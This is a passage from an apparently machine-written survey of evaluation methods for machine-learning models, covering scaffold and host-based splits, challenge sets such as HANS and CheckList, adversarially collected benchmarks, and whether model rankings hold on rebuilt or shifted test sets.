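How much a model's error rises under a non-random split depends heavily on the property being predicted. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) reports that replacing a random split with a scaffold split raised typical error by 83% on FreeSolv, a dataset about the energy of dissolving in water, and by 38% on ESOL, which is about solubility. For lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the rise was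 only 4%. The paper's explanation is that lipophilicity mostly depends on small groups of atoms that occur on many different scaffolds.

*Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) found a similarly small effect for models that predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The best model's AUC fell from 0.972 on random splits to an average of 0.959 over 200 scaffold splits.

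A scaffold split can still be too easy, because molecules with different scaffolds may be very similar. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison on 60 sets of cancer cell data in which scaffold splits gave much higher scores than cluster splits. But it also cites earlier work in which very dissimilar test sets made models look worse than they were on later compounds. In that work, training on older compounds and testing on newer ones gave the most realistic estimates. Most public chemistry datasets don't record the dates needed for this.

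### Computers that appear on both sides

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify encrypted network traffic, for example by the application that produced it. Such a dataset contains many connections started by the same computer, and a random split spreads them across the training and test sets. They compared this with a split that kept all connections started by one computer in the same set.

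| Model | ISCXVPN, random | ISCXVPN, new computers | USTC-TFC, random | USTC-TFC, new computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |

On ISCXVPN, the two pretrained networks beat the linear classifier by 22 to 28 F1 points on the random split, but by only 4 to 5 points on new computers.

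To find out why scores fell, Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Complete overlap raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points compared with no overlap. When they also removed addresses and other identifiers from the data, the gain was only about 8 points. Most of the extra accuracy therefore came from recognising the computers, much as file properties had identified the pneumonia X-rays.

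They also found a problem with removing a clue only at test time. YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points on USTC-TFC when the researchers set the addresses in the test data to zero. When they did the same to the training data and retrained the networks, the loss almost disappeared. The unfamiliar format had therefore caused most of the loss, and the networks performed almost as well without the addresses when they were trained without them.

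### The case for random splits

Random splits have an advantage for comparing two models. Researchers often use a single standard split for years, and a model can come out ahead because it happens to suit that test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six part-of-speech taggers on 20 random splits of the *Wall Street Journal* data. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger was 97.35% accurate and the LAPOS tagger 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. After correcting for 20 comparisons, the Stanford tagger was significantly better on only one of the random splits. On a re-annotated version of much of the same text, it was never significantly better and scored lower than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 splits.

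Most of the other comparisons held up. For instance, the newest tagger beat the second newest in all 20 splits of both versions. Repeated random splits therefore showed which differences depended on the choice of test set. But all the splits had the same gaps, so they could not show whether a tagger was better only on the newspaper's style.

Gorman and Bedrick acknowledge that accuracy was slightly higher on random splits than on the standard one. In the standard split, one training article contains the word "asbestos" 15 times, while the test set contains it once. Shuffling individual sentences would probably put sentences from that article in both sets. *TnT*, a 2000 paper about one of the six taggers, had already argued for keeping test sentences together so that the tagger has to deal with completely unseen articles. Researchers can do this and still use random splits by assigning whole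 articles to the two sets at random and repeating the process many times.

*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) gives broader evidence from 19 languages, including ten indigenous or endangered ones. The task was to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". Liu and Dorr set aside some of each language's words as a "new" sample, then split the rest into training and test sets, either at random or adversarially. They did this with four models and many sample sizes.

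| How they chose the new words | Split of the remaining words | Test F1 minus F1 on new words | Same ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | random | 0.00 | 91.5% |
| At random | adversarial | −0.05 | 90.3% |
| Adversarially | random | +0.15 | 78.7% |
| Adversarially | adversarial | +0.09 | 75.8% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about the effect of gaps. If the new words are drawn at random from the same dataset, a random split has to predict the results on them well, because all the words follow the same distribution. When the new words differed systematically from the rest, both splits overestimated performance, and the random split did so by more.

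Random splits predicted the ranking of the models slightly more often in both settings. Models trained on them also scored higher on the new words, by 0.04 to 0.07 F1 in the harder setting. An adversarial split removes a whole region of examples from the training set, so the model has less variety to learn from. Liu and Dorr don't claim that their results apply to other tasks.

A milder test of rankings comes from drug discovery, where *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) compared methods for selecting promising compounds from an HIV dataset. All the methods did worse on a scaffold split than on a random one, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.964.

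### What re-splitting cannot test

A non-random split changes the training set as well as the test set, which makes a low score hard to interpret. If the dataset in the earlier example, where 4% of reviews are negated, has 50,000 reviews, a random split would put about 1,600 negated reviews in a training set of 40,000. A split by bias groups similar reviews together and puts those with the less common label in each group in the test set. If the groups correspond to key words, all 2,000 negated reviews go into the test set, leaving none for training, and 8,000 plain reviews are added to bring the test set to 10,000.

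The rule that ignores negation scores 80% on the new split, compared with 96% on the random split, so the new split exposes it more clearly. But the new training set contains no negated reviews. A learning algorithm that would have learned about negation from 1,600 examples may now learn the key-word rule only because of the split. The 80% would then be the score of a model that nobody intends to use. Larson and Shah therefore recommend training on all the data when the model is meant for actual use.

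A low score on a hard split could therefore mean that the model missed something it could have learned, or that the training set didn't contain the necessary information. Koh and colleagues' comparison with a model trained on mixed data helps to separate these explanations. If that model does well, the task is possible and the missing examples would have helped, but this doesn't show that any learning algorithm could have succeeded without them.

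Researchers can also change their results considerably through their choice of split. When Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters in their version of the bias split from 5 to 200, the loss of accuracy changed by a median of 15.9 points across 12 datasets. Someone who wanted to make a model look bad could try many splits and report the worst. Larson and Shah recommend always reporting the random split too, along with the exact settings of any other split. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) conclude from a review of 257 papers that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, a milder position than Søgaard had taken six years earlier.

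Re-splitting can occasionally reveal a shortcut even where the dataset has a complete gap. Suppose someone took Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, trained a network on those with the shape on the left, and tested it on those with the shape on the right. Every star would be at the bottom and every moon at the top in the training pictures, and the reverse in the test pictures. A network that had learned to use vertical position would get every test picture wrong. This would be good evidence that such networks tend to rely on position, although the evaluator would have to suspect this before choosing the split.

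But no split of those pictures could include a star at the top left. No split of the IMDb collection could include a five-star review, and no split of the ISOT news articles could include a false report from Reuters. A split can give rare cases a larger share of the test set, but cases the collectors left out have to come from other data.

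## What do challenge sets and adversarially collected tests add?

People can write new examples to test a model on cases missing from its dataset. The author of a challenge set guesses which shortcut a model has learned and writes examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. In adversarial collection, people try examples on a working model and keep the ones it gets wrong.

### Sentences on which a rule fails

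McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that natural language inference models judged a hypothesis to be entailed whenever it reused the premise's words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they expressed this suspicion as three rules.

| Assume entailment if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
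| is an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it.

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from using these rules. In the training set, 2,158 pairs support the first rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the training set. If a random test set had the same share, a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. About half of the exceptions also have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify those correctly with a second shortcut.

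For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template to make HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible. They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI.

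| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, first rule wrong | Second rule wrong | Third rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |

On the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer, every model scored between 93% and 100%. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, but its average of 55% over the whole of HANS doesn't show this, because guessing would give a similar score of 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they were right on 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the others. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why the models nearly always erred by answering "entailment".

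These models date from 2019 or earlier. In Le Bras and colleagues' filtering experiments, RoBERTa, released later that year, handled one of the three kinds of misleading pair well but failed on most pairs of the other two. The method is still in use. Yadav and Bhardwaj's 2026 Hinglish test, for example, uses it to target the rule of flagging any slur.

The models' failures came largely from their training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs with the same structures as HANS to MultiNLI, BERT became almost perfect on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed. But a near-perfect score after such training is weak evidence that a model has dropped the shortcut. When they left some templates out of the extra training data, BERT did well on several of them, but it got none right where an active sentence follows from a passive one, as "The tourists supported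 the authors" follows from "The authors were supported by the tourists". The extra data still included passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow, and BERT may have learned to reject every hypothesis paired with a passive premise.

### Testing one ability at a time

HANS was possible because McCoy and colleagues already suspected a particular shortcut. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a broader approach from software testing, which they call CheckList. The tester goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

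- A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples with known answers. "The food is not poor", for instance, should not count as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

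The last two types need no labelled data, because they compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input. Templates make it quick to write many examples. A template with three slots and ten options for each gives 1,000 test cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates for four kinds of sentence.

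| Example | Commercial systems | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 19–54% | 13% | 3% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 90–100% | 85% | 7% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98–100% | 74% | 30% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40–74% | 98% | 95% |

BERT was right on 91.5% of the ordinary film-review test sentences that contained a negation, and RoBERTa on 93.9%. Neither BERT's failures nor the large difference between the two models can be seen in those figures. The last row is less informative because the correct answer there is "neutral", and both models had trained only on positive and negative examples. They could pass only if they happened to be unsure, so their failures mostly reflect the missing category.

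The list of abilities may be more useful than the templates. In one experiment, 18 people spent two hours looking for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, so these averages are rough. In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's system found many faults it hadn't known about, even though customers had used the system for years and the team already had its own tests for negation.

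Passing such tests proves much less than failing them. The commercial systems all passed simple fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing does not mean the systems are fair. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about challenge sets, adversarial tests and their own contrast sets.

### Writing examples to fool a model

Adversarial collection doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut in advance. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used it to build a dataset for natural language inference in three rounds. Each round worked as follows:

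1. A crowd worker receives a passage and a label, and writes a hypothesis for which that label is correct.
2. The current model classifies the pair and the worker sees its answer. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. The researchers build a test set from confirmed errors only. The training set also includes pairs that the model got right.
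5. They train a stronger model on the enlarged dataset and begin the next round.

The workers tried to fool BERT in round 1 and several versions of RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. Confirmed model errors made up 18.3% of the examples in round 1, 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. Round 3 added sources such as news and fiction, and its rate was 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone.

Scores on the finished test sets look far worse. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 91% to 93% on those datasets but 25% on round 2 and 22% on round 3, where guessing would give 33%. Much of this drop occurs because the test examples were selected for having fooled a model. BERT scored zero on round 1, which consisted entirely of its own errors. The test score therefore measures how a model does on cases that another model, or an earlier version of it, got wrong, while the share of attempts that succeed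 measures how easily people can fool a model.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform, *Dynabench*, initially for inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They reported confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% for the four tasks. The 33% for inference is hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported over their three rounds, because more than 99% of Dynabench's inference examples came from those rounds. The two teams probably counted attempts differently. *Dynatask* (2022) describes later projects on the platform, including a collection of hateful messages that use emojis.

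### Fewer errors or different errors?

Bowman and Dahl argue that finding examples that current models fail on is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their objections is that a new model can top the ranking by making different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer. Suppose model A mislabels 10% of film reviews and model B mislabels 15%, including 40% of the reviews that A gets wrong. On a test made up only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, even though B makes more errors overall.

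Nie and colleagues' results show a milder version of this effect. The three models below were trained on the same data, which included all three adversarial rounds.

| Test set | Model the writers tried to fool | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | none | 86.0% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

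RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on the round aimed at BERT, but by only about one point on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa. On those rounds it also trailed XLNet, a third language model, by two to four points. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 test pairs, so the gap with XLNet could be due to chance, but the drop in RoBERTa's lead over BERT is too large to be.

But more than one model made many of the same errors. BERT trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 29% on rounds 2 and 3, below chance, even though the writers had been trying to fool RoBERTa. Kiela and colleagues propose putting several types of model in the loop to further reduce the dependence on any one model, but concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet.

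Bowman and Dahl's other main objection is that adversarial collection leaves out questions that test skills the model in the loop already has. The best evidence comes from *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), in which Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about the same Wikipedia passages with or without a model to fool. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who earned a bonus for each error had little reason to ask about them. A test built from the questions that fooled BERT would have a new systematic gap in the areas where BERT does well.

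Kiela and colleagues accept that unnatural data is "a real risk". They defend adversarial tests partly by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average in critical systems, and they recommend scoring models on every adversarial round and on good ordinary test sets. This recommendation answers much of the objection about coverage, but it makes the adversarial test a supplement to a random split. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to fool each of several systems. This removes the bias against one model, because every system faces people trying to fool it.

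Adversarial collection doesn't remove artifacts. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 46% on round 2 and 43% on round 3, within three points of the model given both sentences. Nie and colleagues attribute the small difference to the difficulty of the test. Even so, a score in the forties on these rounds is not evidence that a model compared the two sentences.

### Does adversarial data help elsewhere?

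If adversarial examples fill gaps that matter, training on them should improve results on other tests. Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on about 11,300 questions of each kind, adversarial and standard, and measured how often its answers exactly matched the reference answers.

| Test set | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.9% |
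| DROP | 24.4% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 37.0% |

Training on adversarial data raised scores on adversarial tests but lowered them on 11 of 12 other datasets. The exception was DROP, which was also built using a model to reject easy questions. Much of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. When Kaushik and colleagues instead trained on a random sample of all the adversarial group's questions, the average drop on those 11 datasets shrank from 7.3 points to 2.6.

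*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of collecting training data for an inference task over 20 rounds. Writers worked against a model that was updated after each round, against a fixed model, or without a model. Each method added 550 new hypotheses per round. Researchers wrote the roughly 1,000 test examples without looking at any model's answers. Training on examples written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds, training on examples written against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than training on those written without one.

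This is good evidence that adversarial writing can cover more of a task than ordinary writing, given enough rounds. But all the training and test examples were about the same ten passages, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain carries over to new texts. For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues report that after four rounds their model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models in the original HateCheck paper.

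Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that more rounds are not guaranteed to help. They assume that model builders can always reduce the error rate on the current data to some level ε, and that annotators can find every kind of error that remains. Each round adds those errors to the data mixture. If the original data is close enough to the target, a majority vote of the first three models has an error of the order of ε², because the vote is wrong only when at least two of the models are wrong. If ε is 5%, that is around 0.25%, up to a constant factor.

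After that, progress can stop. Once the mixture has 20 equal parts, a model with a 5% error rate could get all of one part wrong and lose everything it learned from that round. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the steady gains that Wallace and colleagues observed.

Wrong labels cause a further problem, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. Suppose 200 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled, and a model answers all of those correctly but makes 100 real mistakes on the rest. Two thirds of its apparent errors are then errors in the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that repeated rounds concentrate the data on mislabelled examples. Checking the labels by hand reduces the problem. A linguist who reviewed examples from Nie and colleagues' data found only 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

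### What each design requires

| Design | What the builders need | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge set such as HANS | a guess about the shortcut | shortcuts that nobody suspected |
| CheckList | a list of abilities and some templates | abilities not on the list, and natural wording |
| Adversarial collection | a current model, writers and checkers | whatever that model already does well |
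| Contrast set | experts who know the task | changes the experts didn't think of |

Adversarial collection costs more per example than ordinary crowd work. Kiela and colleagues estimate that each Adversarial NLI example costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and they expect the cost to rise as models become harder to fool. A hard test can be smaller, though. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

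Experts cost more per hour, and Bowman and Dahl warn that they tend to test the phenomena their field already studies. This is useful for diagnosing a known weakness but less so for covering a whole task. Crowd workers trying to fool a model don't share that habit, but their examples concentrate on that model's weaknesses.

Evaluators can combine these designs. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes the scoring system for Dynabench, calculates a model's inference score from the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets and all three rounds of Adversarial NLI. It offers HANS separately, so the average doesn't hide a model's reliance on word overlap.

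## Do scores and model rankings hold on new data?

Defenders of random splits can concede that scores are often too high but argue that the models are usually ranked correctly, which is all a researcher needs to know which of two methods is better. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks because rankings, unlike scores, carry over from one dataset to another. The most direct check is to test the models on a new sample, collected separately for the same task.

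### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the originals came from. Two of the researchers labelled them, whereas paid students had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Crowd workers looked at 48 candidate images at a time and selected the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The researchers mixed original images into the task and then chose 10,000 new ones with similar selection frequencies.

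| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
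| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. Even the swap at the top of the ImageNet ranking means little, since both models scored 72.2% and the margin of error is about one point. A straight line predicts the new CIFAR-10 accuracies well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

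A model that scores 90% on the original test set would score about 79% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% would score about 88%, so the five-point lead grows to more than eight points.

### Why did the scores fall?

With 10,000 images, sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. Recht and colleagues doubt that test-set reuse caused it either, though that is more plausible because researchers had tuned models on the same test images for almost a decade. If later models scored higher because of that tuning, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on new images, but it grew. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that reuse caused an equal drop in every model's score.

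They suspect that the new images are slightly harder, and offer a simple model of how that could preserve the order. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier j has a skill s_j. The classifier labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

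Φ( (s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

A more skilled classifier is then more accurate on any such test set. If we convert accuracies to the probit scale by applying Φ⁻¹, and plot each classifier's result on one test set against its result on another, the points lie on a straight line. If the new set lowers every classifier's value on this scale by 0.5, an accuracy of 90% becomes 78%, and 80% becomes 63%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, although neither has overfitted. This slightly weakens the argument about reuse, because harder images can widen a later model's lead and hide a small amount of overfitting.

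To find out how much the choice of images matters, Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates, again with correct labels.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

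Changing the selection rule alone moved the average score by about 14 points. The first set is surprisingly hard compared with the original, whose images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71. Noise may partly explain this. About ten workers can give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is, so if the candidates were generally less recognisable than the originals, some would match them only by luck.

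In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching image captions without looking at the images. Models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on the new version. They attribute the drop to a gap in ImageNet, whose collectors chose images by their appearance and so favoured stereotypical views of each object.

Gardner and colleagues point out that collecting more data in the same way captures similar biases. The rebuilt ImageNet test set should therefore have much the same gap as the original, so the fall of 11 to 14 points doesn't measure the gap's effect. A test set designed to differ can produce a much larger fall. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) report in *ImageNot* that the performance of standard ImageNet models fell by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, which varies the viewpoint, background and rotation of objects.

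### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether the straight-line pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on different data, using the probit scale. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the different data that a straight line explains.

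| Training data | Different test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

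On CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing a network's size or using as little as 1% of the training data changed models' accuracy, but the same linear relationship held between their accuracy on the original test set and on new data. This strongly supports using random splits to compare models.

The pattern has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. In the tumour dataset from WILDS, models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

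Their theory suggests when to expect a line. Suppose each class forms a cluster in d-dimensional space, and the new distribution moves the clusters in a random direction. If d is large, that direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction a given linear classifier relies on, so the shift hardly favours one classifier over another. Deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The result no longer holds if someone chooses the direction knowing which classifiers they will test. A gap that lets a shortcut succeed is closer to this case, because the target distribution changes the feature the models learned to use.

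### The same architectures on a different dataset

Hardt's best evidence for stable rankings is the ImageNot experiment. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different as possible, with 1,000 classes that ImageNet doesn't contain. They matched web images to classes by caption, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier could tell images from the two datasets apart 97% of the time.

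They then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. Because they knew the ImageNet ranking, they could have kept tuning each design until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they set an equal tuning budget for every design in advance.

Accuracies ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, but the models ranked in the same order on both. Their improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets were nearly proportional, with a correlation of 0.99. Earlier researchers retrained ImageNet designs on smaller, older datasets and found a strong correlation, but the rankings matched less exactly.

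This experiment compares model designs, not individual trained models. Each network was trained on ImageNot and tested on held-out ImageNot images, so none had to handle a kind of case missing from its training data. The result is good evidence that a random split can identify a better way to build image classifiers, but it is very little evidence of which of two trained classifiers will do better on cases missing from their training data. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their conclusion to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities, and Hardt does not extend it to benchmarks that combine many language tasks into one ranking.

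### How wrong labels can reverse the order

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data can reverse the relation between accuracy on a random split and accuracy on new data. Large networks can fit every training label, even the wrong ones. A wrong label contradicts the relevant features, so the network has to memorise it using irrelevant ones. This may barely reduce accuracy on a random split, but it makes the network sensitive to changes in the irrelevant features.

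Small shifts in many irrelevant features can add up to change a linear classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier labels an image positive if its score is above zero, and a positive image scores 5. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features. If each of those features moves by one unit in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10, to −5, and the label flips. With only 20 irrelevant features, the score would fall to 3 and the label would stay the same. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for shifts that, on average, push against the classifier's weights.

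A larger dataset with the same rate of mislabelling contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations, adding such data raised accuracy on familiar examples and lowered it on shifted ones. Shortcuts make the problem worse, because a network that relies on a simple clue neglects more complex relevant features, leaving them available for memorising the wrong labels.

In one experiment on Colored MNIST, researchers trained small networks to classify digits as below five or at least five. They changed a share of the training labels at random, made colour a clue to the label, and trained the networks until they fitted every training example. In the new test data, the labels were correct and colour was a weaker clue. Networks with higher accuracy on familiar data also did better on the new data when few training labels had been changed, but did worse when many had.

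More than 400 networks trained on satellite images showed the same reversal, with the region of the world as the shortcut. The label noise rate was 50%, which is extreme. With clean labels, the relation stayed positive despite the shortcut. It also stayed positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels. In these experiments, a shortcut alone did not reverse the model rankings.

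### Moving to a new hospital

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest failures. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported an early case in which a pneumonia classifier relied on recognising the hospital an image came from. A classifier that did not use this clue could have ranked lower at the original hospitals and still have been the better choice elsewhere. A hospital considering such a system also needs more than a ranking, since even the best of several classifiers may miss too many patients.

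In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the tumour dataset. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, which differed only in their random seed, for one to ten passes through the data. For a given network, longer retraining usually raised accuracy slightly at familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. Developers often use held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training, and here it would have led them to stop too late.

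The pattern became much clearer when Teney and colleagues added models trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes. They think earlier studies missed such reversals because those studies compared different architectures trained in similar ways, which often behave alike. They found reversals in four of five further datasets, including one where models sort abstracts of scientific papers and the test papers come from a different period.

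An average over all test cases can also hide a large group of cases on which the models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. The training X-rays came from four collections and the test X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on familiar X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new ones. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the new X-rays that made this correlation as negative as possible. It found a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the test set, on which the correlation was −0.60.

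Several checks suggest that the subset is more than a product of chance, although we should expect a search like this to find something. The researchers confirmed the correlation on models that the search had not used. Subsets chosen at random kept a strong positive correlation, and the X-rays that models most often got wrong had a weak positive one, so difficulty doesn't explain the result either. Patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in the subset. In the other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was smaller, ranging from 47% of the test set for detecting toxic comments to 6% for recognising objects in sketches.

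A correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure how much worse the better models were. If a model gains ten points on 23% of the X-rays and loses one point on the other 77%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. A hospital with the same mix of patients should still choose that model, but one that mostly treats the second group should not, and neither could work this out from the overall score alone.

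### Do these benchmarks test for shortcuts?

A straight-line relationship between models' accuracy on the old and new test sets would be weaker evidence for random splits if the new sets left the shortcuts intact. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of them do. They derive conditions under which a change of distribution exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show a line, so they consider these benchmarks unsuitable for testing whether models resist shortcuts.

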